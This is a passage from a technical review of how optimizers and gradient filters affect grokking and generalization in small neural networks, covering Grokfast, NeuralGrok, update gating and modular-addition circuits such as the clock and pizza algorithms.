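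In the theory of Boursier and colleagues, weight decay drives the slow stage after fitting. Grokfast amplifies the loss gradient but not the decay, so with plain gradient descent it would not change the speed of this stage. This could explain why the filter might add little once there is decay.

First-crossing times may understate one benefit of the filter. Without the filter, held-out accuracy repeatedly swung between nearly 100% and below 5% after the networks had generalized. Accuracy stayed high with the window version of Grokfast, but the running-average version was also unstable.

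Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, found even less benefit. They trained fully connected networks from ten random starts per task:

| Task | Epochs without filter | Epochs with Grokfast | Runs with Grokfast that grokked |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 148 | 148 | 100% |
| Sparse parity | 2,000 | 1,629 | 90% |
| Modular addition | 265 | 251 | 100% |
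| Digits, cross-entropy | 2,070 | 2,230 | 100% |
| Digits, squared error | 7,630 | 7,300 | 10% |

None of the improvements was statistically significant. Walker and colleagues were testing a rival method, which penalizes how much the output changes when the input changes slightly, and better settings might have helped Grokfast. The ranking of methods also varied greatly between tasks. ⊥Grad, Prieto and colleagues' rule that removes the part of the gradient parallel to the weights, was eight times as fast as ordinary training on sparse parity but never led to grokking on modular addition.

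### Learning the filter

In NeuralGrok, a small auxiliary network learns how much to emphasize each entry of the gradient. Zhou and colleagues set aside 2% of the training data to train this network. Every few steps, they measure the main network's loss on these examples after an update with the changed gradient, and adjust the auxiliary network to lower that loss. Unlike Grokfast, NeuralGrok therefore selects directly for updates that help on examples the main network is not training on.

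For a gradient g, the auxiliary network produces a positive factor p for each entry, and the new gradient is

g′ = c × (p · g) / ‖p · g‖

where p · g multiplies the two entry by entry and c fixes the length of the result. The auxiliary network computes each factor from the value of that one entry, without any record of earlier steps. NeuralGrok can thus emphasize large or small gradients but has no information about which are slow.

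NeuralGrok was faster than ordinary training on every task, by a factor of 1.4 to 2.9 on the four tasks with two inputs. On the five-input task, ordinary training did not even fit the data within a million steps. But rescaling every gradient to length 1 was enough for the network to learn this task, so some of NeuralGrok's advantage probably comes from the fixed gradient length and not from what the auxiliary network learns.

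The learned factors also transferred poorly. When Zhou and colleagues trained the auxiliary network on other tasks and then used it for subtraction, a long delay remained between fitting the training data and generalizing. So the auxiliary network had not learned a general way to identify gradients that lead to an algorithm.

The five-input task combines several operations, but its training and test questions differ only in their numbers. It therefore does not test whether a network can reuse familiar steps in new combinations.

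### Momentum and the learning rate

If the filter mainly enlarges the effective step, varying the learning rate should show whether larger steps can change the outcome. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) reports a test of six operations at six learning rates. Four operations led to grokking at all six rates, while the two more complex ones never did. In these runs, step size did not affect whether the network found the algorithm.

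Some evidence suggests that momentum may affect whether a network learns the algorithm, not just when. *All You Need Is Momentum* (Claude, 2026), a report by Anthropic's AI model on its own experiments, describes a sharp threshold in a simple network trained on modular addition with Adam. The network never generalized when the momentum constant β₁ was below about 0.03 to 0.05, but grokked reliably above that. However, later experiments in the report showed that momentum was needed only when weight decay was above 1. With less decay, the network grokked even at β₁ = 0.

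This threshold also provides little evidence about slow gradients, because at β₁ = 0.05 Adam's average gives 95% of its weight to the current gradient and is hardly an average over time. Sager and colleagues saw grokking with nine optimizers, contrary to the report's conclusion that only Adam leads to it.

Muscarnera and colleagues' critically damped momentum, described earlier, uses a much longer memory. With a learning rate of 0.01 and decay of 0.001, their formula gives β = 0.9937, so each gradient eventually has about 158 times its usual effect. They include weight decay in the gradient that the momentum accumulates, so the momentum also makes leftover weight shrink faster. Grokfast does not change how fast it shrinks.

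Muscarnera and colleagues compared the optimizers over ten random starts and a fixed amount of training. On modular addition, their method reached a mean held-out accuracy of 95%, against 70% for Adam and less than 2% for SGD, AdamW and Muon. On sparse parity, it reached 89%, against 70% for AdamW, the next best. The low scores for AdamW and Muon on modular addition are surprising, since both led to grokking in many experiments described above. Short training or unsuitable settings may explain these scores, so the size of the method's advantage is uncertain.

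A higher learning rate alone does not explain the result. When Muscarnera and colleagues gave Adam the same raised learning rate, training became unstable. But in their theory, the method reaches the minimum-norm solution sooner without changing which solution weight decay favors.

Switching to critically damped momentum late in training also slightly lowered the held-out loss of two small language models, with 14 and 38 million weights. Adam reached a smaller weight norm but a higher loss, so a smaller norm did not mean better performance on this task.

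### Slow gradients in language models

The closest relative of Grokfast for larger models is AdEMAMix. As *The AdEMAMix Optimizer* (2024) explains, raising Adam's momentum constant makes it too insensitive to recent gradients. AdEMAMix therefore keeps the usual fast average, m, and adds a much slower one, n, with a gain K:

step = α (m + K n) / (√v + ε)

Here v comes from the unfiltered gradient. A steady gradient therefore leads to larger steps, whereas with Grokfast Adam's rescaling cancels the increase.

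*How Multi-Timescale Memory Cools Optimization* (Graldi, Orvieto and Koloskova, 2026) studies why AdEMAMix outperforms AdamW on a language model with 124 million weights. AdEMAMix's slow average of past gradients accounted for only about 5% of the squared length of each update, yet the weight norm grew to about six times what it was with AdamW.

Over many steps, small moves in a consistent direction can carry the weights farther than larger random moves. In 10,000 steps, random moves of length 1 carry the weights a distance of about 100, while steady moves of length 0.2 carry them 2,000. Weight decay limits this growth, but the slow average still affects the weight norm much more than it affects any single update.

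Because the language model normalizes its internal values, the growing norm acts like a gradual cut in the learning rate. The spikes that Barron and colleagues studied have a similar effect, but a sudden one.

To test this, Graldi and colleagues trained with AdamW while forcing the weight norm to follow the path it took in an AdEMAMix run. This closed most of the gap in held-out loss between the two optimizers. Forcing AdEMAMix to follow AdamW's norm removed most of AdEMAMix's advantage, even after they retuned the learning rate. When they held the norm fixed for both optimizers, about a third of the gap remained.

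In this model, most of the benefit of amplifying slow gradients came from an unplanned learning-rate schedule, which a programmer could also set directly. Graldi and colleagues measured the loss on web text, which a model can lower by storing facts as well as by learning rules.

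## Can blocking some updates keep a network from memorizing?

Grokfast compares gradients from different training steps, while update gating can compare gradients from different training examples. It blocks a weight's update if the gradients from too few examples agree with it. Such gates keep networks from memorizing random labels, but it is much less clear that they lead a network to learn a multi-step algorithm. The gate with the most striking effect works only if the trainer knows in advance which inputs are irrelevant.

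### Directions that many examples share

*Coherent Gradients* (Chatterjee, 2020) proposed an explanation of why networks generalize even though they have enough weights to memorize their data. The total gradient is the sum of the gradients of the individual examples, so training takes large steps in directions where many of these gradients agree and small steps in directions that lower the loss on only one example. Training therefore favors changes that lower the loss on many examples at once. Those changes should also work on unseen examples, because leaving out any one training example would hardly affect them.

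Gradient descent works this way in the 101-weight example. Sign descent does not, so the explanation does not carry over directly to Adam.

To test the idea, Chatterjee randomly reassigned the labels of some MNIST digits. A network with 2,048 hidden neurons eventually fitted the wrong labels as well as the correct ones, but it learned the correct ones faster.

Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, measured how far the gradients agree. For a sample of m examples with gradients g, they computed

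coherence = m × ‖mean of g‖² / mean of ‖g‖²

This is m if all the gradients are identical and 1 if they are all at right angles. It is roughly the number of training examples that a step along one example's gradient helps, counting that example. In the 101-weight example it is 50.5, because such a step lowers the loss on its own training example and, half as fast, on each of the 99 others.

For ResNet-50, an image classifier, the coherence of 50,000 ImageNet photographs was around 20 while the loss was falling. With random noise in place of the photographs, coherence usually stayed below 5. But in AlexNet, an older classifier, it reached 40 on noise. Coherence in AlexNet's first layer was still about 1, so an average over the whole network can hide memorization in one part.

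Amarel, Hengartner and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization vs. Memorization in Autoregressive Deep Learning*, used related measurements to examine networks that simulate fluid flow. The physical law is the same at every moment, so what a network learns from one moment should improve its predictions for all the others. In their networks, this benefit shrank quickly as the time between moments grew, which suggests that the networks had learned many local rules rather than the general law. Amarel and colleagues used the measurements only to diagnose the networks, not to change the updates.

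### Clipping the outliers

If directions with little support cause memorization, suppressing them should prevent it. Chatterjee's method, winsorized gradient descent, limits the most extreme gradients before averaging them:

step for weight j = −α × mean over i of clip(gᵢⱼ, lⱼ, uⱼ)

Here gᵢⱼ is the gradient of example i for weight j, and lⱼ and uⱼ are the cth and (100 − c)th percentiles of that weight's gradients across examples. Any gradient outside these limits is replaced by the nearer limit. Setting c to 0 gives ordinary gradient descent, and setting it to 50 uses only the median gradient for each weight.

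In the 101-weight example, each separate weight receives a nonzero gradient from one example and zero from the other 99. Clipping the single most extreme value turns that one gradient into zero, so the separate weights never move. The shared weight receives the same gradient from every example, so clipping does not change it. Training ends at s = 1, the pure rule. Sign descent would also end there if the clipping came first.

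Chatterjee tried this on MNIST with a network of three hidden layers and batches of 100 images. Reassigning a quarter of the labels at random leaves 77.5% of all labels correct, since some images get their old label back. When the method clipped two or more values at each end, training accuracy never rose above 77.5%, so the network was no longer memorizing the wrong labels. But with heavy clipping, accuracy on both training and test images peaked and then fell. Chatterjee attributes this partly to steps that no longer lower the training loss.

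The method also takes a lot of computation, because it needs a separate gradient for every example, while ordinary training computes only their sum. Chatterjee and Zielinski therefore developed a faster version that computes the gradients of three small batches and updates each weight with the median of the three values. If a weight's gradient is large in one batch but near zero in the other two, the median is also near zero, so the weight barely changes.

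They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet after replacing half of the training images with noise. SGD fitted all the images. With the median, the network learned the real images but not the noise. The gap between training and test accuracy shrank from 77 to 26 percentage points, mostly because training accuracy fell. The figures imply a test accuracy of about 23% with SGD and at most 24% with the median. Without noise images, the gap shrank only from 47 to 43 points. Blocking memorization did little to improve what the network learned from real photographs. Training was also unstable at some learning rates.

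### Requiring the signs to agree

*Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (Parascandolo, Neitz and colleagues, 2020) compares learning to studying two second-hand books of chess puzzles. One has the solutions marked with red arrows and the other has them written in by hand. A student could get every puzzle right by reading the arrows in one book and the notes in the other, without learning chess. Averaging gradients allows a network to learn in the same way, because a pattern that works in only one book still contributes to the average.

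Their AND-mask updates a weight only if enough sources of data, called environments, push it in the same direction. With d environments, the condition for weight j is

|Σ sign(gₑⱼ)| ≥ τ d

where the sum runs over the environments e, and τ is a threshold between 0 and 1. With ten environments and τ = 0.8, at least nine must agree. If the signs were random, only about 2% of the weights would pass.

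The main test was a classification task in which a difficult pattern, two interlocking spirals, was the same in every environment, while simple shortcuts differed between environments. Even with all the environments pooled, a straight boundary based on the shortcuts separated the two classes perfectly. On test data with random shortcuts, only networks trained with the AND-mask reached perfect accuracy. Dropout, weight penalties and two methods designed for multiple environments all failed. The mask worked most reliably when combined with a weight penalty.

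In that test, the researchers supplied the mask with the environment each example came from. For the CIFAR-10 photographs, they treated every image as its own environment. Even a low threshold stopped the network from memorizing random labels, but it still learned and generalized when the labels were correct. When a quarter of the labels were random, the network often gave the true label for mislabeled images. Its test accuracy kept improving slowly, while the ordinary network's peaked early and then declined.

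They also trained a network to imitate a skilled player of CoinRun, a video game, on 64 levels. For speed, this version of the mask compared gradients from successive steps, each on one level. After equally large searches for good settings with and without the mask, the best networks with it had a lower loss on new levels than the best without it.

Parascandolo and colleagues doubt that the AND-mask is practical for every application. *SAND-mask* (2021) lists several of the AND-mask's failure modes and proposes an improved version. Checking whether updates agree also cannot expose a shortcut that holds throughout the training data. In the digit experiment of Dragutinović and colleagues, the bright pixel marked every training image, so images of the same digit would all push the network toward using it.

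### Masks based on momentum

Some gates use information that an optimizer already has. A cautious optimizer, for example, skips a weight's update when the current gradient and the momentum have opposite signs. This adds almost no overhead, but it measures agreement over time rather than between examples. If the 101-weight model trains on all its examples at every step, each weight's gradient keeps its sign until the model fits the data, so the cautious rule blocks the separate weights no more than the shared one.

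Joo, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *On Surprising Effectiveness of Masking Updates in Adaptive Optimizers*, introduced a related method called Magma. It treats each block of weights, such as a matrix, as a unit. At every step, a coin flip decides whether the block moves at all. If it does, Magma multiplies the update by a score based on the angle between the block's gradient and its momentum:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−cos/2))

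Here cos is the cosine of the angle, and Magma averages the score over recent steps. Because a cosine lies between −1 and 1, the score stays between 0.38 and 0.62, so disagreement with the momentum never blocks an update. The coin flip alone determines which updates are blocked. The score scales the remaining updates, and its largest possible value is about 1.65 times its smallest.

The coin flip itself penalizes steps in sharply curved directions. Suppose it cancels half of the updates and doubles the others, so that the average step stays the same. In a valley of curvature h, a regular step Δ adds ½hΔ² to the loss through the curvature. A step that is 2Δ half the time and zero otherwise adds twice as much on average. Random masking should therefore steer training toward flatter regions. That would not necessarily favor an algorithm, because in Acharya and Dhakal's account the lookup table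 lies in the flat valley.

Joo and colleagues trained language models on web text and measured perplexity on held-out text. For a model with a billion weights, perplexity was 16.35 with Adam, 15.92 with a cautious version of Adam and 13.71 with Adam plus Magma. Muon's figure, which they took from another study, was 14.52. For a model with 130 million weights trained with RMSProp, random masking alone lowered perplexity from 22.64 to 21.81 and Magma lowered it to 21.66, so most of the gain at that size came from random masking.

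These results come from held-out data, so they show more than a faster fit to the training text. But they do not distinguish stored facts from learned rules, and the main experiments do not include random labels or an algorithmic task.

### Freezing the weights of irrelevant inputs

A more drastic gate keeps certain weights at their random starting values throughout training. Zhang and Liu (2026) did this in *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory*, using artificial data where they knew exactly which inputs mattered. They trained networks with 3,124 inputs and one hidden layer of 256 neurons on 8,192 examples, without weight decay.

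In Zhang and Liu's main task, the answer is the sign of a sum of ten terms, each +1 or −1 times a fixed weight. Three terms are single hidden signs with weight 4, three are products of two signs with weight 2, three are products of three signs with weight 1, and the last is a product of four signs with weight 1.5. In half of the examples, which Zhang and Liu call the fourth stage, the first nine terms nearly cancel out and the last one decides the answer. In these examples, the first nine terms predict the answer no better than chance, so a network must use the product of four signs to do better.

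Only 80 of the inputs carry the hidden signs. Another 320 carry unrelated signs, and 2,724 are pure noise. The table gives accuracy on new fourth-stage examples, averaged over three runs:

| Treatment of the irrelevant inputs | SGD with momentum | Adam | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present, all weights trained | 50.2% | 50.4% | 49.9% |
| Present in training, removed for the test | 50.1% | 50.2% | 50.5% |
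| Present, but their weights frozen | 70.6% | 68.5% | 69.0% |
| Removed in training, present in the test | 77.1% | 70.5% | 70.9% |
| Removed in both | 83.1% | 79.7% | 72.8% |

Frozen weights still pass the irrelevant inputs on to the hidden neurons, so the improvement came from preventing those weights from adapting. The irrelevant inputs probably help the network tell individual training examples apart. In any finite dataset, noise correlates slightly with the answers by chance, and the total squared correlation grows with the number of noisy inputs. A network can use these chance correlations to fit its training examples without learning the product. Freezing only the weights for the unrelated signs or only those for the noise left accuracy at about 50%, so either group of inputs may be enough for the network to memorize.

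Changing the optimizer did not have the same effect. Zhang and Liu tried twenty configurations without freezing, including Lion, Shampoo, AdEMAMix and a cautious version of AdamW, and all of them scored between 49.9% and 50.5% on the fourth stage.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit depends on which weights are frozen. It froze 779,264 of the 800,514 weights, or 97%, and included no comparison with a network that had equally few trainable weights chosen in another way. Weight decay might also have contributed to the benefit.

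In an earlier experiment, freezing seemed to help AdamW much more than other optimizers. On a task with eight possible answers, it raised accuracy from 45% to 95% with AdamW, but only from 97% to 98% with SGD and Shampoo. However, each optimizer was run only once, and all three used a learning rate of 0.05, 50 times the value common in the AdamW experiments above. AdamW's low accuracy without freezing may be due to an unsuitable learning rate.

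### Muon's lead on a rare pattern

In another task, the answer was the product of two signs, but which two depended on the type of example. The three types made up 60%, 30% and 10% of the data. Muon's overall accuracy was only about 1 percentage point higher than SGD's, but on the rarest type it reached 67.6%, compared with 55.6% for SGD and 56.0% for Adam.

When Zhang and Liu froze the weights attached to the noise inputs, accuracy on the rarest type rose to 84.4% with Muon, 84.9% with SGD and 88.6% with Adam. Muon's 12-point lead over SGD disappeared, and the gap narrowed by 12 to 13 points in each of the three runs. Muon's equal treatment of strong and weak patterns may still explain its original lead, but the rare type was as rare as before, so the lead depended on interference from the noise as well as on rarity.

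Muon also led only in accuracy. In the first set of runs, its average cross-entropy on the test data was 48, compared with 0.63 for SGD. Assigning 50% probability to each of two answers gives 0.69, so the Muon network was extremely confident in many of its wrong answers.

Muon did worse than SGD and Adam on a task with a strong misleading input. The correct answer was the majority of 17 signs, but an extra input matched that answer 90% of the time in training and 50% of the time in the test. Accuracy was 62% with Muon and 67% with SGD and Adam. Reversing the misleading input changed 74% of the Muon network's answers. When Zhang and Liu removed this input from training, all three optimizers reached about 80%.

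### Failures that remain without irrelevant inputs

Removing misleading and irrelevant inputs does not always help. A fourth task combined the ten-term sum with both kinds of input. Even when Zhang and Liu removed them all from training and testing, fourth-stage accuracy was only 52.4% with SGD, 51.1% with Adam and 50.7% with Muon. This could be because the fourth stage made up a quarter of this dataset instead of half, or because the hidden signs were harder to detect.

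They also trained smaller networks on parity without any irrelevant inputs. The answer is the product of k hidden signs, and knowing all but one of them gives no information about it. All three optimizers did well up to k = 8, then fell behind at different rates:

| Number of signs k | SGD with momentum | Adam | Muon | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.2% | 98.6% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| 9 | 92.0% | 89.5% | 84.6% | 99.9% |
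| 10 | 84.8% | 78.1% | 75.0% | 99.8% |
| 11 | 63.4% | 55.8% | 52.3% | 99.7% |
| 12 | 52.9% | 51.9% | 49.9% | 99.5% |

At k = 11, training accuracy was about 79 to 80% with every optimizer, but the networks differed in how well they generalized to new examples. The ranking of the optimizers is uncertain because Muon's best results for every k from 7 to 12 came at the lowest learning rate tested, and a lower rate might improve them.

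High accuracy in this test does not show that a network learned an algorithm, because a lookup table with 256 entries could also have achieved it. Eight signs have only 256 combinations, so each occurred about 32 times in the training data, and the test used the same combinations with new noise.

### Switching weights on gradually

A gate can also follow a schedule. Dragutinović and colleagues used one on their cycle task with an unseen skip to make AdamW train one attention head after another, as gradient descent tends to do. At first, AdamW could change only part of the first head. The rows of the two matrices that determine where this head attends became trainable one at a time. The second head began training only when all of these rows were trainable.

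AdamW predicted the unseen skip better with this timetable than without one, although the outcome varied greatly with the learning rate. This supports the idea that learning one part at a time helps a network find a common rule.

They write that orthogonalization rules out the same approach for Muon. But Zhang and Liu froze parts of a matrix under Muon by setting their gradients to zero and restoring the frozen weights after every step. A similar procedure might make the timetable possible.

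### Gates and multi-step algorithms

Of these gates, only the timetable has been tested on something close to a multi-step algorithm, since the cycle task requires a network to apply a short calculation to a new case. Zhang and Liu's products require a network to combine several inputs, but not to reuse learned steps in a new order. The experiments on winsorizing and the AND-mask used images, spirals and a video game. Jia's method only protects a solution that the network has already found.

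The gates also require different information from the trainer. Freezing requires a list of irrelevant inputs, which hardly anyone has for real data. The AND-mask needs environment labels to remove shortcuts like those in the spiral task. Magma and cautious optimizers need neither, but there is no evidence that they prevent memorization. The timetable needs a suitable order and speed, which a trainer could search for only with test cases that show whether the network has found the rule.

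Winsorizing seems to need only one number, c, and Ali's task with two successive operations shows why it could be hard to choose. The task has 720 training questions. If a network stores each step separately, about six questions use each step, while only one uses each entry in a table of complete answers. Clipping one extreme value would block the table but not the steps. Clipping seven, or about 1% of the questions, would block both. In a random batch of 100 questions, most steps occur once or not at all, so clipping even one value would usually block them.

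Real networks share weights between steps, which may make the problem less severe. But a gate that only counts examples cannot distinguish a rare step from a memorized answer. It would also stop a language model from learning facts that appear only once, such as most people's birthdays.

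## Do different optimizers find different algorithms, or the same one laid out differently?

Two networks that both answer unseen sums correctly can still differ internally. On modular addition, the evidence suggests that networks learn the same wave-based computation under every optimizer that leads to grokking, but spread it over different numbers of neurons and frequencies. The differences in spread are well measured, but it is less certain that the computation is the same, because a lookup table would also pass some of the tests for it.

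### How many neurons take part

In their experiments on addition modulo 31, Sager and colleagues also measured how many of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer take part in the computation. A neuron can affect the answer only through its outgoing weights. If aⱼ is the norm of neuron j's outgoing weights, the effective number of neurons is

(Σ aⱼ)² / Σ aⱼ²

Ali used the same formula for singular values. For four neurons with norms 1, 1, 1 and 1, the formula gives 4. For norms 3, 3, 1 and 1, it gives 64/20 = 3.2, and for norms 1, 1, 0 and 0, it gives 2. Dividing by the number of neurons gives the participation ratio, which is 1, 0.8 and 0.5 in these examples.

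With backpropagation and Adam, the effective number of neurons was about 154, and about 84 neurons were nearly unused, with outgoing weights less than a tenth of the average size. When the network first fitted its training data, almost all 256 neurons still had equally large outgoing weights. The effective number fell during the delay before grokking and changed little afterward, so the circuit shrank while the network moved from the lookup table to the algorithm.

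### Giving every neuron an equally large gradient

To find out what causes the shrinking, Sager and colleagues changed the gradient before passing it to Adam. For each neuron in the first hidden layer, they took the gradient gⱼ of its incoming weights and rescaled it to the average length:

g̃ⱼ = gⱼ × (average length of all the gⱼ) / (length of gⱼ)

Two neurons with gradients of length 4 and 1 would both get a gradient of length 2.5, each in its original direction. Training with these equal-length gradients raised the effective number of neurons from 154 to 254 and left none nearly unused. Held-out accuracy fell slightly, from 99.8% to 97.6%. Switching to equal-length gradients after grokking also raised the effective number, which passed 243 within 300 epochs, and the network kept answering unseen sums correctly.

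Outgoing weights are an imperfect measure, because a neuron with large outgoing weights may rarely be active. The researchers therefore also removed each neuron in turn and recorded how much the correct answer's logit changed. The participation ratio of these changes rose from 0.42 to 0.80, so equal gradients did spread the computation across more neurons.

The proposed explanation is that a neuron stays in use only if its gradient is large relative to the other terms in its update. In the main experiments, the other term was coupled weight decay, λw, which is added to the loss gradient before Adam rescales the sum. Suppose a weight is 0.1 and λ is 0.001, so the decay term is 0.0001. If the loss gradient is −0.001, the sum is negative and the weight grows. If it is −0.00001, the sum is positive and the weight shrinks. Because Adam rescales the sum, the second weight shrinks about as fast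 as the first one grows.

Four versions of training, with five runs each, separated the gradient from its ratio to the decay:

| Gradient of each neuron | Decay of each neuron | Effective number of neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | 155 |
| Made equally large | Unchanged | 254 |
| Unchanged | Rescaled to give the same ratio as in the row above | 254 |
| Made equally large | Rescaled to restore the original ratio | 147 |

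The outcome follows the ratio rather than the gradient's size. Adam's ε can have a similar effect when gradients become so small that ε dominates the denominator, and so can the decay of each neuron's gain, an adjustable scaling factor. The evidence for ε is weaker, because restoring the original ratio removed only about half of the effect.

This explanation also limits what the comparison of optimizers can show, because the way weight decay enters the update seems to matter more than which optimizer is used. Networks trained with seven alternatives to Adam, including Muon, Lion and Shampoo, used between 120 and 157 neurons, while those trained with Nero, which rescales each neuron's gradient separately, used 252. But all seven had coupled decay, and Nero had no weight decay. Adam-mini also rescales per neuron but was tested with coupled decay, and its networks used about 150 neurons. With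 AdamW, whose decay is decoupled, the same kind of network used about 233 neurons without any change to the gradients.

### Deleting neurons, pruning and learning a new task

The number of neurons in use has practical consequences. Sager and colleagues compared the ordinary Adam network with the one trained on equal gradients:

| Test | Ordinary gradients | Equal gradients | New network |
|---|---|---|---|
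| Neurons removed, most harmful first, before accuracy falls below 50% | 23 | 61 | – |
| Share of neurons removable, smallest outgoing weights first, with accuracy still above 90% | 62% | 20% | – |
| Epochs to learn subtraction | 640 | 1,540 | 1,410 |
| Epochs to learn multiplication | 1,800 | 1,940 | 1,200 |

The spread-out network survives damage better, while the concentrated one is easier to compress. The concentrated network also learned subtraction more than twice as fast, mostly because its nearly unused neurons were free for the new task. In one experiment, it took 652 epochs and the spread-out network took 1,480. When the researchers deleted the nearly unused neurons before retraining, the concentrated network took 1,204 epochs, so these neurons account for about two thirds of the difference. They gave no consistent advantage when the new task only relabeled the answers, as in a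 + b + 7, because both networks could keep their hidden features.

A network may need fewer neurons than its effective number. The AdamW networks had nearly equal outgoing weights, but careful pruning reduced them to 77 neurons with 95% accuracy, about the same as the 70 for Adam with coupled decay. In a layer of 2,048 neurons, the same procedure left 73 with ordinary gradients and 171 with equal ones. The size of an extracted circuit therefore depends on the training method as well as the task.

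The condition on gradients and decay also held in a small language model with 30 million weights, trained on simple children's stories. With Adam and coupled decay, 24% of the neurons in its feed-forward layers were nearly unused after training. Adjusting each neuron's decay to the size of its gradient cut this to 1.3% and slightly lowered the held-out loss, from 1.378 to 1.367. AdamW, which decouples the decay, left only 0.9% nearly unused and reached a lower loss, 1.330. Most language models already use decoupled decay, so they may have little of this problem. The test measured only how many neurons the model uses, since nobody knows which algorithms it learned.

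### Few frequencies or many

Wang looked at frequencies instead of neurons. In one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 97, AdamW concentrated the embeddings on a few frequencies, while Muon left them spread almost evenly. Wang measured this by squaring each frequency's share and adding the squares. The sum is 1 if there is only one frequency and 1/48, or about 0.021, if all 48 are equally strong. It was 0.085 with AdamW and 0.022 with Muon. Wang calls the measure a coarse proxy because it averages over the whole embedding, so an even result can mean either that every part of the embedding contains all frequencies or that each part contains a different one.

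AdamW trained the embeddings in both cases, so any effect of Muon on them is indirect. A random embedding also has an even spectrum, so Wang checked whether the embeddings in the Muon networks had changed during training. With both optimizers, the change in the embedding was about 99% as long as the starting embedding. Wang concludes that the Muon networks reached a different solution rather than keeping their starting embeddings. But weight decay could produce the same figure by shrinking the random embedding to 1% of its size, which would leave its even spectrum intact. The hidden layers could then pick out the frequencies they need.

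Janati and colleagues provide better evidence that Muon changes the frequencies the network computes with. They measured the vectors that enter the readout, where a wave can vary with both input numbers. The effective number of waves was 326 with Muon and 5 with AdamW. When they removed Muon's orthogonalization and the preceding rescaling, the number fell to 4. Many of Muon's waves may be irrelevant to the answer, because waves that depend only on the sum made up 28% of the total strength, compared with 91% for AdamW. Even among the sum-only waves, the Muon networks typically needed 12 or 13 frequencies to reach 95% accuracy, while the AdamW networks needed 3.

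These results are consistent with the finding that Muon and Adam use similar numbers of neurons, because a hundred neurons can all carry the same frequency or each carry a different one. The studies also used different networks and different forms of weight decay. Using more frequencies doesn't change the algorithm either. In the example with modulus 7, adding a second and a third wave only increased the correct answer's lead.

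### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, described what a difference of algorithm could look like. Their "clock" is the method explained at the beginning, which multiplies sines and cosines to add the two angles. The "pizza" starts from the same circle but takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions. With w = 2πk/P as before, the midpoint is

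cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the center, so the network can find the answer by identifying the line. The midpoint can be on either side of the center, but doubling its angle removes this ambiguity and turns the half-sum into the full sum. Because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, the doubling requires only absolute values, which standard neurons can compute easily. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) notes that Zhong's team confirmed the doubling by listing the layer's outputs for all inputs but did not explain how the layer produces them.

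The two methods give candidate c different scores:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

With modulus 7 and k = 1, both 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 equal 2. The clock gives the correct answer a score of 1 in both cases. The pizza gives it 0.90 for 5 + 4 but only 0.22 for 6 + 3, because 6 and 3 are almost opposite each other on the circle and their midpoint is close to the center. Other frequencies make up for this. With k = 2, the pizza's score for 6 + 3 is 0.90.

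Zhong and colleagues found the pizza algorithm in a transformer whose attention was fixed to be equal everywhere. When they kept only one circle of its embeddings, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its logits, compared with 75% for the clock formula. They then varied the proportions of fixed and learned attention. More learned attention led to the clock algorithm, and wider networks needed more of it before they switched. Many networks fitted neither algorithm, since only about a third of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles. The experiments varied the architecture and not the optimizer.

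To tell the pizza and clock algorithms apart, they measured how much the correct answer's logit varies among pairs with the same difference a − b, relative to how much it varies over all pairs. This "distance irrelevance" was 0.17 in their pizza example and 0.85 in their clock example. Sager and colleagues found values above 0.97 for every learning rule that grokked, so none of those networks used the pizza algorithm.

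However, the choice of network may explain this result. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* that the shape of a network's internal representation depends on how it receives the two numbers. A network that adds their vectors first forms a disc in which the difference a − b matters, as in the pizza algorithm. A network that receives the vectors side by side can keep the two angles separate, and the difference hardly matters. Sager and colleagues used the second type, so they were likely to find high distance irrelevance with any optimizer.

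Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also question whether the clock and the pizza are different algorithms. They examined the trained networks that Zhong's team had published and found the same disc in both, just before the neurons' activation function. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both networks as approximate versions of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from several remainders. For example, 8 is the only number below 15 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. In the networks, each frequency raises the scores of a set of regularly spaced answers, and the correct answer is the one whose score every frequency raises. So two networks can share an algorithm in this broad sense and still compute its steps differently.

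A fair test of the optimizer would need an architecture that allows both solutions. One could set the mixture of attention in Zhong and colleagues' transformer near the switching point and train it from the same starting weights with AdamW and with Muon. One could then keep only one frequency at a time and check whether the correct answer's score depends on a − b. If it did with only one of the optimizers, the choice of optimizer would have changed the individual steps of the algorithm.

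### A lookup table that passes a Fourier test

To show that a network uses the Fourier algorithm, researchers often keep only the waves that depend on a + b and check whether the answers are still right. Janati and colleagues warn that this filtering is itself much of the reason the answers come out right.

A wave over pairs of numbers has one frequency for a and one for b, and it depends only on the sum if the two are equal. Raising a by t and lowering b by t leaves such a wave unchanged. All the other waves cancel out when one averages over every t from 0 to P − 1. Filtering an output h is therefore the same as averaging it over all questions with the same answer:

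filtered h(a, b) = (1/P) Σₜ h(a + t, b − t)

Suppose the modulus is 3 and a lookup table stores only 0 + 0, 0 + 1 and 1 + 1. It gives the correct answer to each of these sums a score of 1, and every other score is 0.

| Questions with the same answer | Answer | Correct answer's scores before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 + 0, 1 + 2, 2 + 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ |
| 0 + 1, 1 + 0, 2 + 2 | 1 | 1, 0, 0 | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ |
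| 1 + 1, 0 + 2, 2 + 0 | 2 | 1, 0, 0 | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ |

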